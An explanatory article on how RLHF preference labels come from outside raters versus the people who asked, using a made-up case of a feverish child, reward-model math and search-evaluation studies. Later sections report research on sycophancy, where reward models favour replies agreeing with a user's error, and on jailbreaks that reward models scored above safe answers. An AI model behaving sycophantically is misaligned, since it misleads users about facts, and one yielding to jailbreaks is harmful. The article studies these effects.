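# Raters who judge AI answers to other people's requests

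## Who asks, who judges and who lives with the answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behavior from human judgments of which answer to a request is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses preference labels, each of which records a judgment that one answer is better than another or a score for a single answer. Large developers employ full-time annotators to supply these labels, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025), a study of how to learn from a product's users instead.

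Judging an AI answer involves up to three people. The requester wrote the request because they wanted an answer. The beneficiary is the person whose life the answer affects, usually the requester but sometimes their child, patient or client. The rater judges the answer, and is called an outside rater if somebody else wrote the request.

### One question through the pipeline

In a made-up case, a father tells a chatbot that his four-year-old daughter has had a fever since last night and is hardly drinking, and asks whether to take her to a doctor or wait. He is the requester and his daughter is the beneficiary. He leaves out that she was born very early and that the nearest clinic is ninety minutes away. Facts like these are hidden context because they affect which answer is better, but the rater does not see them.

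Suppose the developer samples his question for training, and a model writes two answers. One tells him that most fevers pass, explains how to get fluids into a small child and lists the signs that she needs a doctor. The other tells him to take her to a doctor today. A contractor who knows nothing else about the family reads the question and both answers and picks one, and that choice is the preference label.

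Thousands of such picks go into training a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until it tends to score the answers raters picked above the ones they passed over. Then the assistant answers a new batch of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant toward answers that score well, without any person judging them. Nobody in this process asks the father which answer he could use or finds out how his daughter was two days later.

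### Outside raters

To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each request, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI's customers wrote about 26,600 of the roughly 33,000 requests behind the reward model's training data, typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The contractors wrote the other 6,600 or so, because OpenAI needed instruction-like requests before it had a model that customers would send them to.

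The customer figures count requests by who wrote them, and the contractors did the ranking. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, misreads the figures to mean that customers supplied comparisons, and finds it unclear how they could have done so without guidelines. The survey found no further information on how OpenAI chose its prompts for GPT-4 and later work.

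Ouyang and colleagues recognized this difficulty and warned that contractors might misread what a prompt's writer meant. They told contractors to do their best to infer the requester's intent and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Early on, contractors also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". Possible harm, which depends on the girl, is most of what matters for the father's question.

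The volunteer project OpenAssistant split the roles further, dividing the work into separate tasks among more than 13,500 volunteers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). One volunteer might write an opening prompt, another might reply as the assistant, and several others would rank the replies. The process did not send the replies back to the prompt's writer for judgment. The writer may not have wanted an answer anyway, in which case the prompt had raters but no real requester. Writing prompts was so popular that the project ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and its guidelines asked for diverse and challenging prompts.

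These datasets are several years old, but the arrangement persists in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia released in March 2025. The requests come from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two public collections of what people had typed to chatbots. Two vendors recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to judge the answers, with three to five annotators on each comparison.

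Nvidia's annotators were further removed from the people asking than InstructGPT's were. In conversations with several turns, the Nvidia team had other models write new versions of the assistant's earlier replies to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, and annotators saw only the new versions. So an annotator may read a person's follow-up question below a reply that the person never received.

The team also discarded a comparison when even the three closest annotators' ratings differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it probably also removes some requests where the better answer depends on who is asking. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would be perfect, but they computed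 it after this filtering, and it measures only agreement among raters.

### Raters who write the request themselves

In another common design, the rater writes the request. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any text-based task. At each turn the worker saw two replies and continued with the more helpful and honest one. For Meta's Llama 2 models, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers using Meta's criteria. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a total of over a million comparisons. Meta kept a similar process for the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). More recently, in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts submitted prompts, compared several models' answers and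 marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable.

Raters who write the requests themselves resemble users judging answers to their own questions, and they know what each request was supposed to mean, which removes one source of error. But they may have no real need for the answer. Crowdworkers have to come up with something to ask, and Anthropic suggested ideas, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and requesting a summary, having the model make an angry email friendly, or asking it whether it has a family. Meta made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved and aimed them at areas where the model lagged, so those requests served the training program. In the part of Anthropic's data that dealt with harm, workers tried to draw out bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery they presumably weren't planning, and deliberately picked the more harmful reply.

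Such a worker, writing the fever question, can decide that the child is four and that the fever began last night. But she has no daughter to check on and no ninety-minute drive to weigh against waiting, and she won't find out the next morning which answer was right. The father would base his label on his own situation, while she bases hers on one she made up, in as much detail as she bothered to give it. Some workers surely did bring real worries to the task, and Anthropic's instructions allowed for that and included a remark that someone in a difficult personal situation may want empathy, but the labels don't show which worries were real.

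Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations, which made the reviewers outside raters. Bai and colleagues found that agreement between author and reviewer was not a good measure of a conversation's quality, because authors who took up difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. They attributed this to the choice between replies getting harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. Reviewers who did not know what the author wanted would produce the same pattern, and the trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

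### Requesters who judge, and a mixed case

A requester label is a preference label from the person who made the request. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected many such labels for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by paying 1,500 people to choose a topic, write to several models and rate the replies.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, gets its labels from visitors. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The visitor can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, and over three million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

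Even these labels may come from people who don't need the answer. A visitor to a site for comparing models may well type a riddle to see which model fails. Visitors also vote after reading the answers, usually before anyone could have acted on them.

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries first ranked answers to prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, and then ranked answers to prompts of their own. In both parts they went by personal opinion instead of a rubric. They were therefore outside raters in the first part and closer to requesters in the second. They were told to keep personally identifying information out of their prompts, a prudent rule that may also have removed some of the detail people would normally include in a personal question.

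Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, combines both kinds of judge on a single answer. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark an answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned these signals into preference labels by giving each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

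An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. The researchers then paired differently scored answers to the same question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes, so the asker's acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with one upvote scores 2, the same as an unaccepted answer with three. If the unaccepted answer has seven upvotes, it scores 3 and ranks above the one the asker chose. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. With a programming bug, the asker can run the fix and confirm that it works, while an experienced reader may notice that it opens a security hole. Anthropic first trained its reward models on such data, then on smaller sets of hand-made labels, including the 2022 crowdworker data, so the training also included some askers' judgments of answers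 to their own questions.

### Whose preferences the model follows

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT follows mostly the preferences of their contractors and of themselves. The contractors were mainly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced the model through the requests they chose to send, but they came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks.

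The researchers also saw that a customer and the customer's own users can want different things. A company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customer then writes the prompt, the users live with the answer, and the contractor sees neither group. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model to one group for one application, and said explicitly that they were not presenting researchers, contractors or customers as the right source of preferences.

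The InstructGPT researchers hired a second set of contractors who had produced no training data, and these people preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors within it. The models had evidently learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But both results compare contractors with other contractors, so they don't show whether the customers who wrote the requests would have chosen the same answers.

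How much this matters depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. An outside rater can extend the designers' judgment well, because whether an answer obeys a formatting rule or a safety policy has little to do with the father. The contractor's pick is much weaker as evidence of what would help him, since she has only a couple of lines of text to go on. As a member of the public, she might have some authority over what a chatbot may tell anyone about fevers, but she has none over what suits this family. The paper's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the model that fits each. A developer could then keep outside raters for some of the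 work and use other sources of judgment for the rest.

### Why developers use outside raters

Cost is one reason that contractors, rather than the people who asked, judge the answers. A contractor who ranks nine answers to one request produces 36 pairwise comparisons in one sitting. The person who made the request, such as a worried parent, is unlikely to do that. Even with contractors, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, to save money.

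Privacy can be a problem whether contractors or the requesters themselves judge the answers. Contractors have to be shown customers' requests. OpenAI took requests only from the Playground, where it could more easily get informed consent through a pop-up notice, and it filtered its training prompts for personally identifying information. Meta left its users' data out of the example answers that it used to start Llama 2's training. Asking requesters themselves would avoid showing their questions to strangers, but a developer who wanted to go back later to the father who asked about his child's health would have to keep his question linked to a way of reaching him.

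Developers also want control over who judges and how. They can screen, train and dismiss contractors and answer their questions, whereas a product's users, as *Users as Annotators* points out, have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently. OpenAI's screening test measured, among other things, how well a candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%. This kind of screening makes the data more consistent, but it also selects people who judge as the researchers do, not necessarily as the requesters would.

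The best reason to have someone other than the asker judge an answer is expertise. People often ask because they do not know, so they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. They also observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although these companies had the strongest models. A pediatric nurse who has never met the family might well pick the better answer about the fever more often than the father would, and she would do better still if she could first ask him two or three questions.

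## What an outside rater's label measures and how its errors reach the model

The contractor who chose between the two fever answers may have picked the one she would like to receive herself, the one she thought the father wanted, or the one she thought best for his daughter. The label doesn't show which standard she used, though the three can lead to different choices. She may like short, firm answers and so prefer the one that sends the girl to a doctor. She may gather from the father's wording that he hopes to hear he can wait, but believe that a feverish child who is hardly drinking needs a doctor.

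### What developers ask raters to judge

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions that InstructGPT's contractors used in the final evaluation of the models, and the excerpt includes all three standards. An answer counts as helpful if it follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", so the contractor has to guess what the requester wants. When two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, she has to judge the beneficiary's interests and give the lower rank to the answer more likely to harm the people the task affects most. For borderline cases, she should ask which answer she would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help her with the task. (Search engines similarly tell their raters to judge as the user would.) She has to imagine being the requester,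 but with only a few lines of text to go on, she will probably rely mostly on her own tastes.

This rule for borderline cases may well determine the outcome of many of the comparisons where the choice of standard matters, since in an easy comparison the same answer is better by all three standards.

The contractors' priorities also changed between training and evaluation. Helpfulness to the user came first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation, unless one answer was much more helpful and the request was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. The same contractor could therefore have ranked the two fever answers one way for training and the other way for evaluation without changing her mind about either. If she could not tell which answer was more likely to hurt someone, the evaluation rule was to mark a tie. The reward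 model's training dropped ties, so if contractors also followed that rule on training data, their doubts did not reach the model.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they aligned InstructGPT to the user's inferred intention "for simplicity", and acknowledged that intentions, preferences and interests are different things. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged helpfulness in some tasks and harm in others, and Anthropic trained some models on both kinds of label, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022).

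In a more recent project, OpenAI openly asked raters for their personal taste. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for which about 1,000 people from 19 countries read prompts from a hypothetical user and ranked four answers to each. They ranked the answers first "according to their own preference", in OpenAI's words, and then by what would be best for the world. Neither ranking measures what the hypothetical user wants or would benefit from. In about 41% of the assessments, the participant was "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot such a question. This design would be a poor way to label the fever question, but it is reasonable for contested public questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy, because the person asking has no special claim to decide what a good answer is.

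### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Medicine has a similar problem when a relative has to decide for a patient who cannot speak for himself. Bioethicists distinguish between substituted judgment, where the relative makes the choice the patient would have made, and best interests, where the relative chooses the option with the best outcome for the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* gives the usual order, which leaves out the relative's own preferences. A written advance directive comes first, then substituted judgment, then best interests if the relative knows little about the patient's preferences.

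*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well people manage substituted judgment. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Each patient said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and the surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

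The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient did not do significantly better than legally assigned next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not significantly help. Some individual studies did find that such conversations helped, including a 1994 study of 50 pairs listed in the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. The median agreement in that review is 71%.

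These numbers are not an estimate of how often AI raters are right. End-of-life choices are unusually hard to predict, and judging a spreadsheet formula is much easier. But many surrogates had known the patient for years, while the contractor has only the father's message.

Predictions can also be accurate overall but miss most of the people with uncommon preferences. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, they were right 87% of the time but identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.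 Guessing the more popular option every time would have been slightly more accurate in both scenarios, at 97.5% and 90.5%. A rater who pictures a typical requester is doing much the same thing, and so misjudges requesters who are not typical.

Surrogates do not always apply the standard they are supposed to, either. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict a patient's wishes. Five would not use it, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Raters may also depart from their instructions, and a preference label alone would not show it.

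### Four kinds of error

A label on the father's question can go wrong through random noise, missing facts, substituted taste or unequal stakes.

Random noise includes slips, fatigue and nearly arbitrary choices between similar answers. Another rater, or the same rater on another day, might err in the opposite direction. Raters can also go wrong because they lack facts. No contractor knows about the girl's premature birth or the ninety-minute drive, so even one who reasons flawlessly from the text may pick the worse answer.

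Substituted taste means that the rater judges by her own preference instead of the requester's. If the contractor likes firm instructions and the father wants to understand the reasons, she may choose the wrong answer for him even if she knows everything about his family. Unequal stakes are a problem even when every label is correct. A simple preference label records which answer is better but not by how much, so a comparison where the worse answer wastes ten minutes counts as much as one where it delays treatment for a sick child.

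Adding raters reduces only random noise. If each rater independently picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16%. But if a missing fact leads 70% of raters to the wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, about 78% of the time with three raters and 84% with five.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point algebraically in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of preferring an answer has shifted by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Their numbers are illustrative, and their claim that stressful working conditions change raters' judgment is still a hypothesis, but the algebra holds for any shared error.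 When the error comes from facts that requesters leave out, f is close to 1 because hardly any outside rater knows those facts.

Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

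For the same reason, agreement among raters is weak evidence that they agree with requesters. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and the second team, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high given how complex the task is, but neither figure includes customers' judgments. Two contractors who both assume that the four-year-old with a fever is otherwise healthy will agree about the answer, but both may be wrong about her.

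### From labels to reward scores

Most reward models turn labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turned around, the formula gives the score gap that best fits the labels. If a share p of raters prefers A, then:

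r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap depends only on how often raters pick A, not on how much better or worse A is for anyone.

Suppose many parents send a chatbot exactly the father's words. Answer A says that most fevers pass, and answer B says to see a doctor today. In 80% of the families, the child is not especially vulnerable. In arbitrary units of welfare, A is worth +2 to these families and B only +1, because B sends them on an unnecessary trip. The other 20% have a vulnerable child, and for them A is worth −10 and B +1.

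On average, A is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and B is worth 1.0. If the assistant has to give everyone the same answer, it should give B.

If the parents label the answers and each judges the family's interest perfectly, the 80% with ordinary children pick A. The reward gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39 in favor of A, even though A does harm on average. Outside raters who picture an ordinary child might pick A 95% of the time, which gives a gap of ln 19 = 2.94. Their labels make the error larger, but both sets of labels rank A first.

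| What the assistant does | Ordinary families get | Vulnerable families get | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the answer with the higher reward, under either set of labels | A | A | −0.4 |
| Always sends the child to a doctor | B | B | 1.0 |
| Knows each family's circumstances | A | B | 1.8 |

Requester labels alone therefore do not prevent the loss. It comes from the unequal stakes and from a reward model that receives the same words from both groups and can give each answer only one score. Random noise, missing facts and substituted taste were not causes, because every parent in the example labeled correctly. If the reward model's input also included whether the child was vulnerable, the parents' labels would be enough, because the parents within each group all pick the better answer. The assistant would then need the same information when it replied. Outside raters who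 had that information might label as well as the parents, and researchers have begun to test this.

The example also shows that agreement between raters can be a misleading measure of how good their labels are. Outside raters agree with each other 90.5% of the time, but with parents of vulnerable children only 5% of the time. Parents agree with each other less often, 68% of the time, because their children differ.

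The assistant may not switch to A completely, because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for the ideal result, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, mean welfare is 0.3. With λ at 1, training on the parents' labels raises A's share to 80% and lowers mean welfare to −0.12, while training on the outside raters' labels raises A's share to 95% and lowers mean welfare to −0.33. With λ at 0.5, the shares become 94% and 99.7%, so a weaker penalty erases most of the advantage of asking the parents.

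A real assistant has more than two possible answers. It could tell parents to wait unless the child was premature or lives far from care, or it could ask about those things first, and either reply might recover most of the loss. Whether training favors such replies depends on the labels. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions count a request for clarification as helpful when the user's instruction is too confusing, but the father's question is clear. They also warn against overly long answers, and a rater who pictures an ordinary child may see the extra conditions as padding.

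Experiments on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests) show that reward gaps affect behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, the researchers used public reward models to score 64 generated replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the error scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

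Shapira and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that real requesters would label as well as the parents in the example. People tend to favor answers that match their beliefs, and someone who writes a question with a mistaken premise usually believes the premise. They therefore conjecture that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on labels from independent raters, but they do not test this. If they are right, requester labels would reduce errors that come from missing facts but add errors that favor the requester's beliefs.

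Reward models also depart from their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to differ in superficial features. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The test targeted known weaknesses, so the rate for ordinary answers is probably lower. The paper attributes the problem partly to small imbalances in the training data that reward models magnify.

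### Borda count

With only two possible answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens with more than two. It defines hidden context as any information that affects people's labels but that the reward model does not receive. This includes who the rater is, which standard the rater applied, and the requester's circumstances if the rater knows them.

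They proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with another answer. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores imply for each answer matches its average win rate in the data. A higher score always implies a higher average win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average gets the higher score.

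The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of answers, unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any answer any score. (It also uses a small technical penalty on large scores.) Real training meets none of these assumptions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's further objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of answers and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is best read as describing the method's target under ideal conditions.

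The winner can also depend on which other answers are being compared. If four sloppy answers, each worth 0 to every family, are added to the fever example, A still beats each of the other answers 80% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.80. B loses to A 80% of the time but always beats the sloppy answers, for an average of (0.2 + 4) / 5 = 0.84. B now gets the higher reward, though no parent has changed their mind. This result is better for the families, but only by luck. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists failing to choose the Condorcet winner as a known defect of Borda count.

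Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that this ranking matches the ranking by average welfare if hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise, drawn independently for each answer from the same distribution. The fever example breaks that condition because the child's vulnerability changes A's value by 12 points and doesn't change B's. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

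Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone will in some cases rank answers wrongly by average welfare, even with unlimited data. In the fever example, if A were worth −2 to vulnerable families instead of −10, its mean would be 1.2 and it would be the better single answer. Yet the parents would make exactly the same choices as before, so no method could tell the two situations apart from their labels. Developers would have to collect something else, such as how strongly people feel, what their circumstances are or what happened afterward. Using strength of feeling has its own risks, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be harmful.

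Hidden context has a detectable effect in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. That figure was 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model's training data didn't show which standard each label reflected, so the model had to blend the two.

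The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that hidden context may matter. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the range, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

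This method can pick up only context that influenced the labels. Parents who know about a premature birth choose differently from other parents, and that difference appears in the data. Outside raters who don't know about the birth have no such reason to disagree, so the model may predict a narrow range of scores for the answer that is dangerous to this girl.

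## How often outside raters and requesters disagree

To find mistakes that outside raters share, researchers need the requester's judgment of the same answers. Some of the clearest comparisons come from web search, because search companies also pay people to judge results for other people's queries.

### Google's experiments with query owners

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked a large pool of paid raters in the United States to look through their Google history and submit searches they had made for their own reasons. Over 19 weeks the raters submitted 23,530 queries. In each of six experiments, a query went to its owner and five other raters from the same pool. Everyone saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had typed the query, or said they had no preference.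 Raters could recognize their own queries only from memory.

To score these choices, the researchers needed a right answer that did not come from either group. For five of the experiments, they took a list of Google results and made a worse version of it, reasoning that Google's order is better on average than any rearrangement. Choosing the better list scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse list scored −1. A group's mean score is therefore its share of right choices minus its share of wrong ones.

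| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Outside raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's result 1, then 12–20 | Result 1, then 42–50 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Top ten | Top ten, with two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Top ten | Results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12–20 | The same list with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
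| 5 | Top ten for a query of five or more words | Top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The last two columns give the minimum number of raters needed, with each judging one query, to show with 95% confidence that the better list wins. That number was up to 44% lower when the raters owned the queries they judged.

Owners had the higher mean score in all five experiments. The difference was statistically significant in Experiments 1, 2 and 5 but not in 3 and 4. Experiments 1 to 4 used the same random sample of 5,000 queries, and Experiment 5 used 4,870 long queries.

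The gap in mean scores was small, from 0.003 to 0.049. A gap of 0.049 would result if about five in every 100 raters moved from no preference to the better list, or if half as many moved from the worse list to the better one. In Experiment 1, owners mainly had no preference less often than other raters, while in Experiment 5 they mainly chose the worse list less often. The worse version of one query in Experiment 5, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", left out "Mastercard", and the owner presumably knew best whether that word mattered.

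A small gap can still save many judgments, because the number needed depends on the square of the mean score:

judgments needed = (1.96 × standard deviation of the scores / mean score)²

If outside raters' scores average 0.10 and owners' scores average 0.14, with the same spread, owners need about half as many judgments. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.34, owners need 22% fewer. So owners' labels are most useful when the two options are close in quality, as two answers from the same AI model often are.

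Memory may have helped the owners in Experiments 2, 3 and 5, where the better list was Google's actual top ten, which they might have seen before. Memory is a poor explanation for Experiment 1, because both of its lists kept Google's first result and replaced the other nine. The scoring method may also have lowered owners' scores. The worse list was worse only on average, so an owner who knew it had the page she needed lost a point for choosing it.

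Experiment 6 tested a real change to Google's search algorithm, so nobody knew in advance which list was better. Human raters had previously judged the change fairly negatively, while live traffic measurements had been much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outside raters again disliked the change and owners were roughly neutral, a statistically significant difference. Of the six experiments, this was the only one in which the two groups would have led Google to different conclusions. Hiring more outside raters would only have made Google more confident that the change was bad. Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose the change or the traffic data, and they conceded that this kept them from making the argument convincing.

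They also listed practical obstacles. They could not find the people behind the queries in Google's logs, so they had to recruit raters first and then ask them for queries. Raters drop out of a long study, which leaves their queries without owners. The submitted queries were also atypical, with about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries, possibly because people chose the corrected version of a search from their history. The researchers still expected owners' judgments to become necessary as search engines tailored results to each person's location and history, since an outsider might be unable to judge such results at all. The same concern applies to AI assistants that remember earlier conversations.

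### Why rankings of systems barely change

An older study, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), seems to contradict these results. It used data from TREC, a series of workshops that compare search systems on shared topics and documents. For each of 48 topics, NIST, the US standards agency, had three sets of independent judgments about which documents were relevant. One set came from the primary assessor, who had written the topic, and two came from other assessors.

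The assessors' judgments differed substantially, but they produced similar rankings of search systems. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A mean of 0.938 therefore means that about 97% of pairs kept their order on average. Voorhees concluded that comparisons between systems are stable whoever judges the documents.

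The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different things. Voorhees tested whether the order of the systems changed. The order did not change in Google's first five experiments either, since outside raters also preferred the better list on average every time, although it took more judgments to show it.

TREC's outside assessors also knew more than Google's raters about what the author wanted. Google's raters saw only the query, while each TREC topic came with a description and a narrative, together about 85 words long. In a later TREC collection, the narrative for "hubble telescope achievements" ruled out pages that covered only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. The authors had also made up these topics for an evaluation, so they had less private knowledge to leave out than someone with a real need.

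Outside raters' errors change a ranking only if they favor one system over another. Suppose raters undervalue cautious medical answers. If two chatbots are equally cautious, both lose about as many points and the better one still ranks higher. If only one is cautious, it loses points on each cautious answer and the other doesn't. This may have happened in Google's Experiment 6.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's test under conditions closer to those of chatbot raters. It used 43 short queries from Bing's logs, with no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics who study search re-judged the results on a four-point scale, with two judging each query. They often disagreed with the original judges, but their judgments again ranked the search systems in a similar order, with correlations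 of 0.88 to 0.90.

For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know how it would affect them. The other annotator rejected nearly every document, imagining a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and the study cannot show which was closer to what the real searcher wanted, because that person took no part in it.

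Some systems changed rank under the new judgments. Search systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most and often fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of judgments had fitted some systems to those judges' opinions. If they are right, rankings are least trustworthy for systems that developers have optimized to match the judges' opinions, such as assistants trained on preference labels.

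*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges. Gold judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, silver judges were experts who had not written them, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, although gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones. The choice of judges had a small but consistent effect on the systems' scores and rankings. Expertise apparently makes up for some of what an outside rater lacks. In the feverish girl example, a pediatric nurse would be a silver judge and most contractors would be bronze. The girl's father fits none of the three groups, because he knows the situation but not the medicine.

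### Searchers' own labels at Bing

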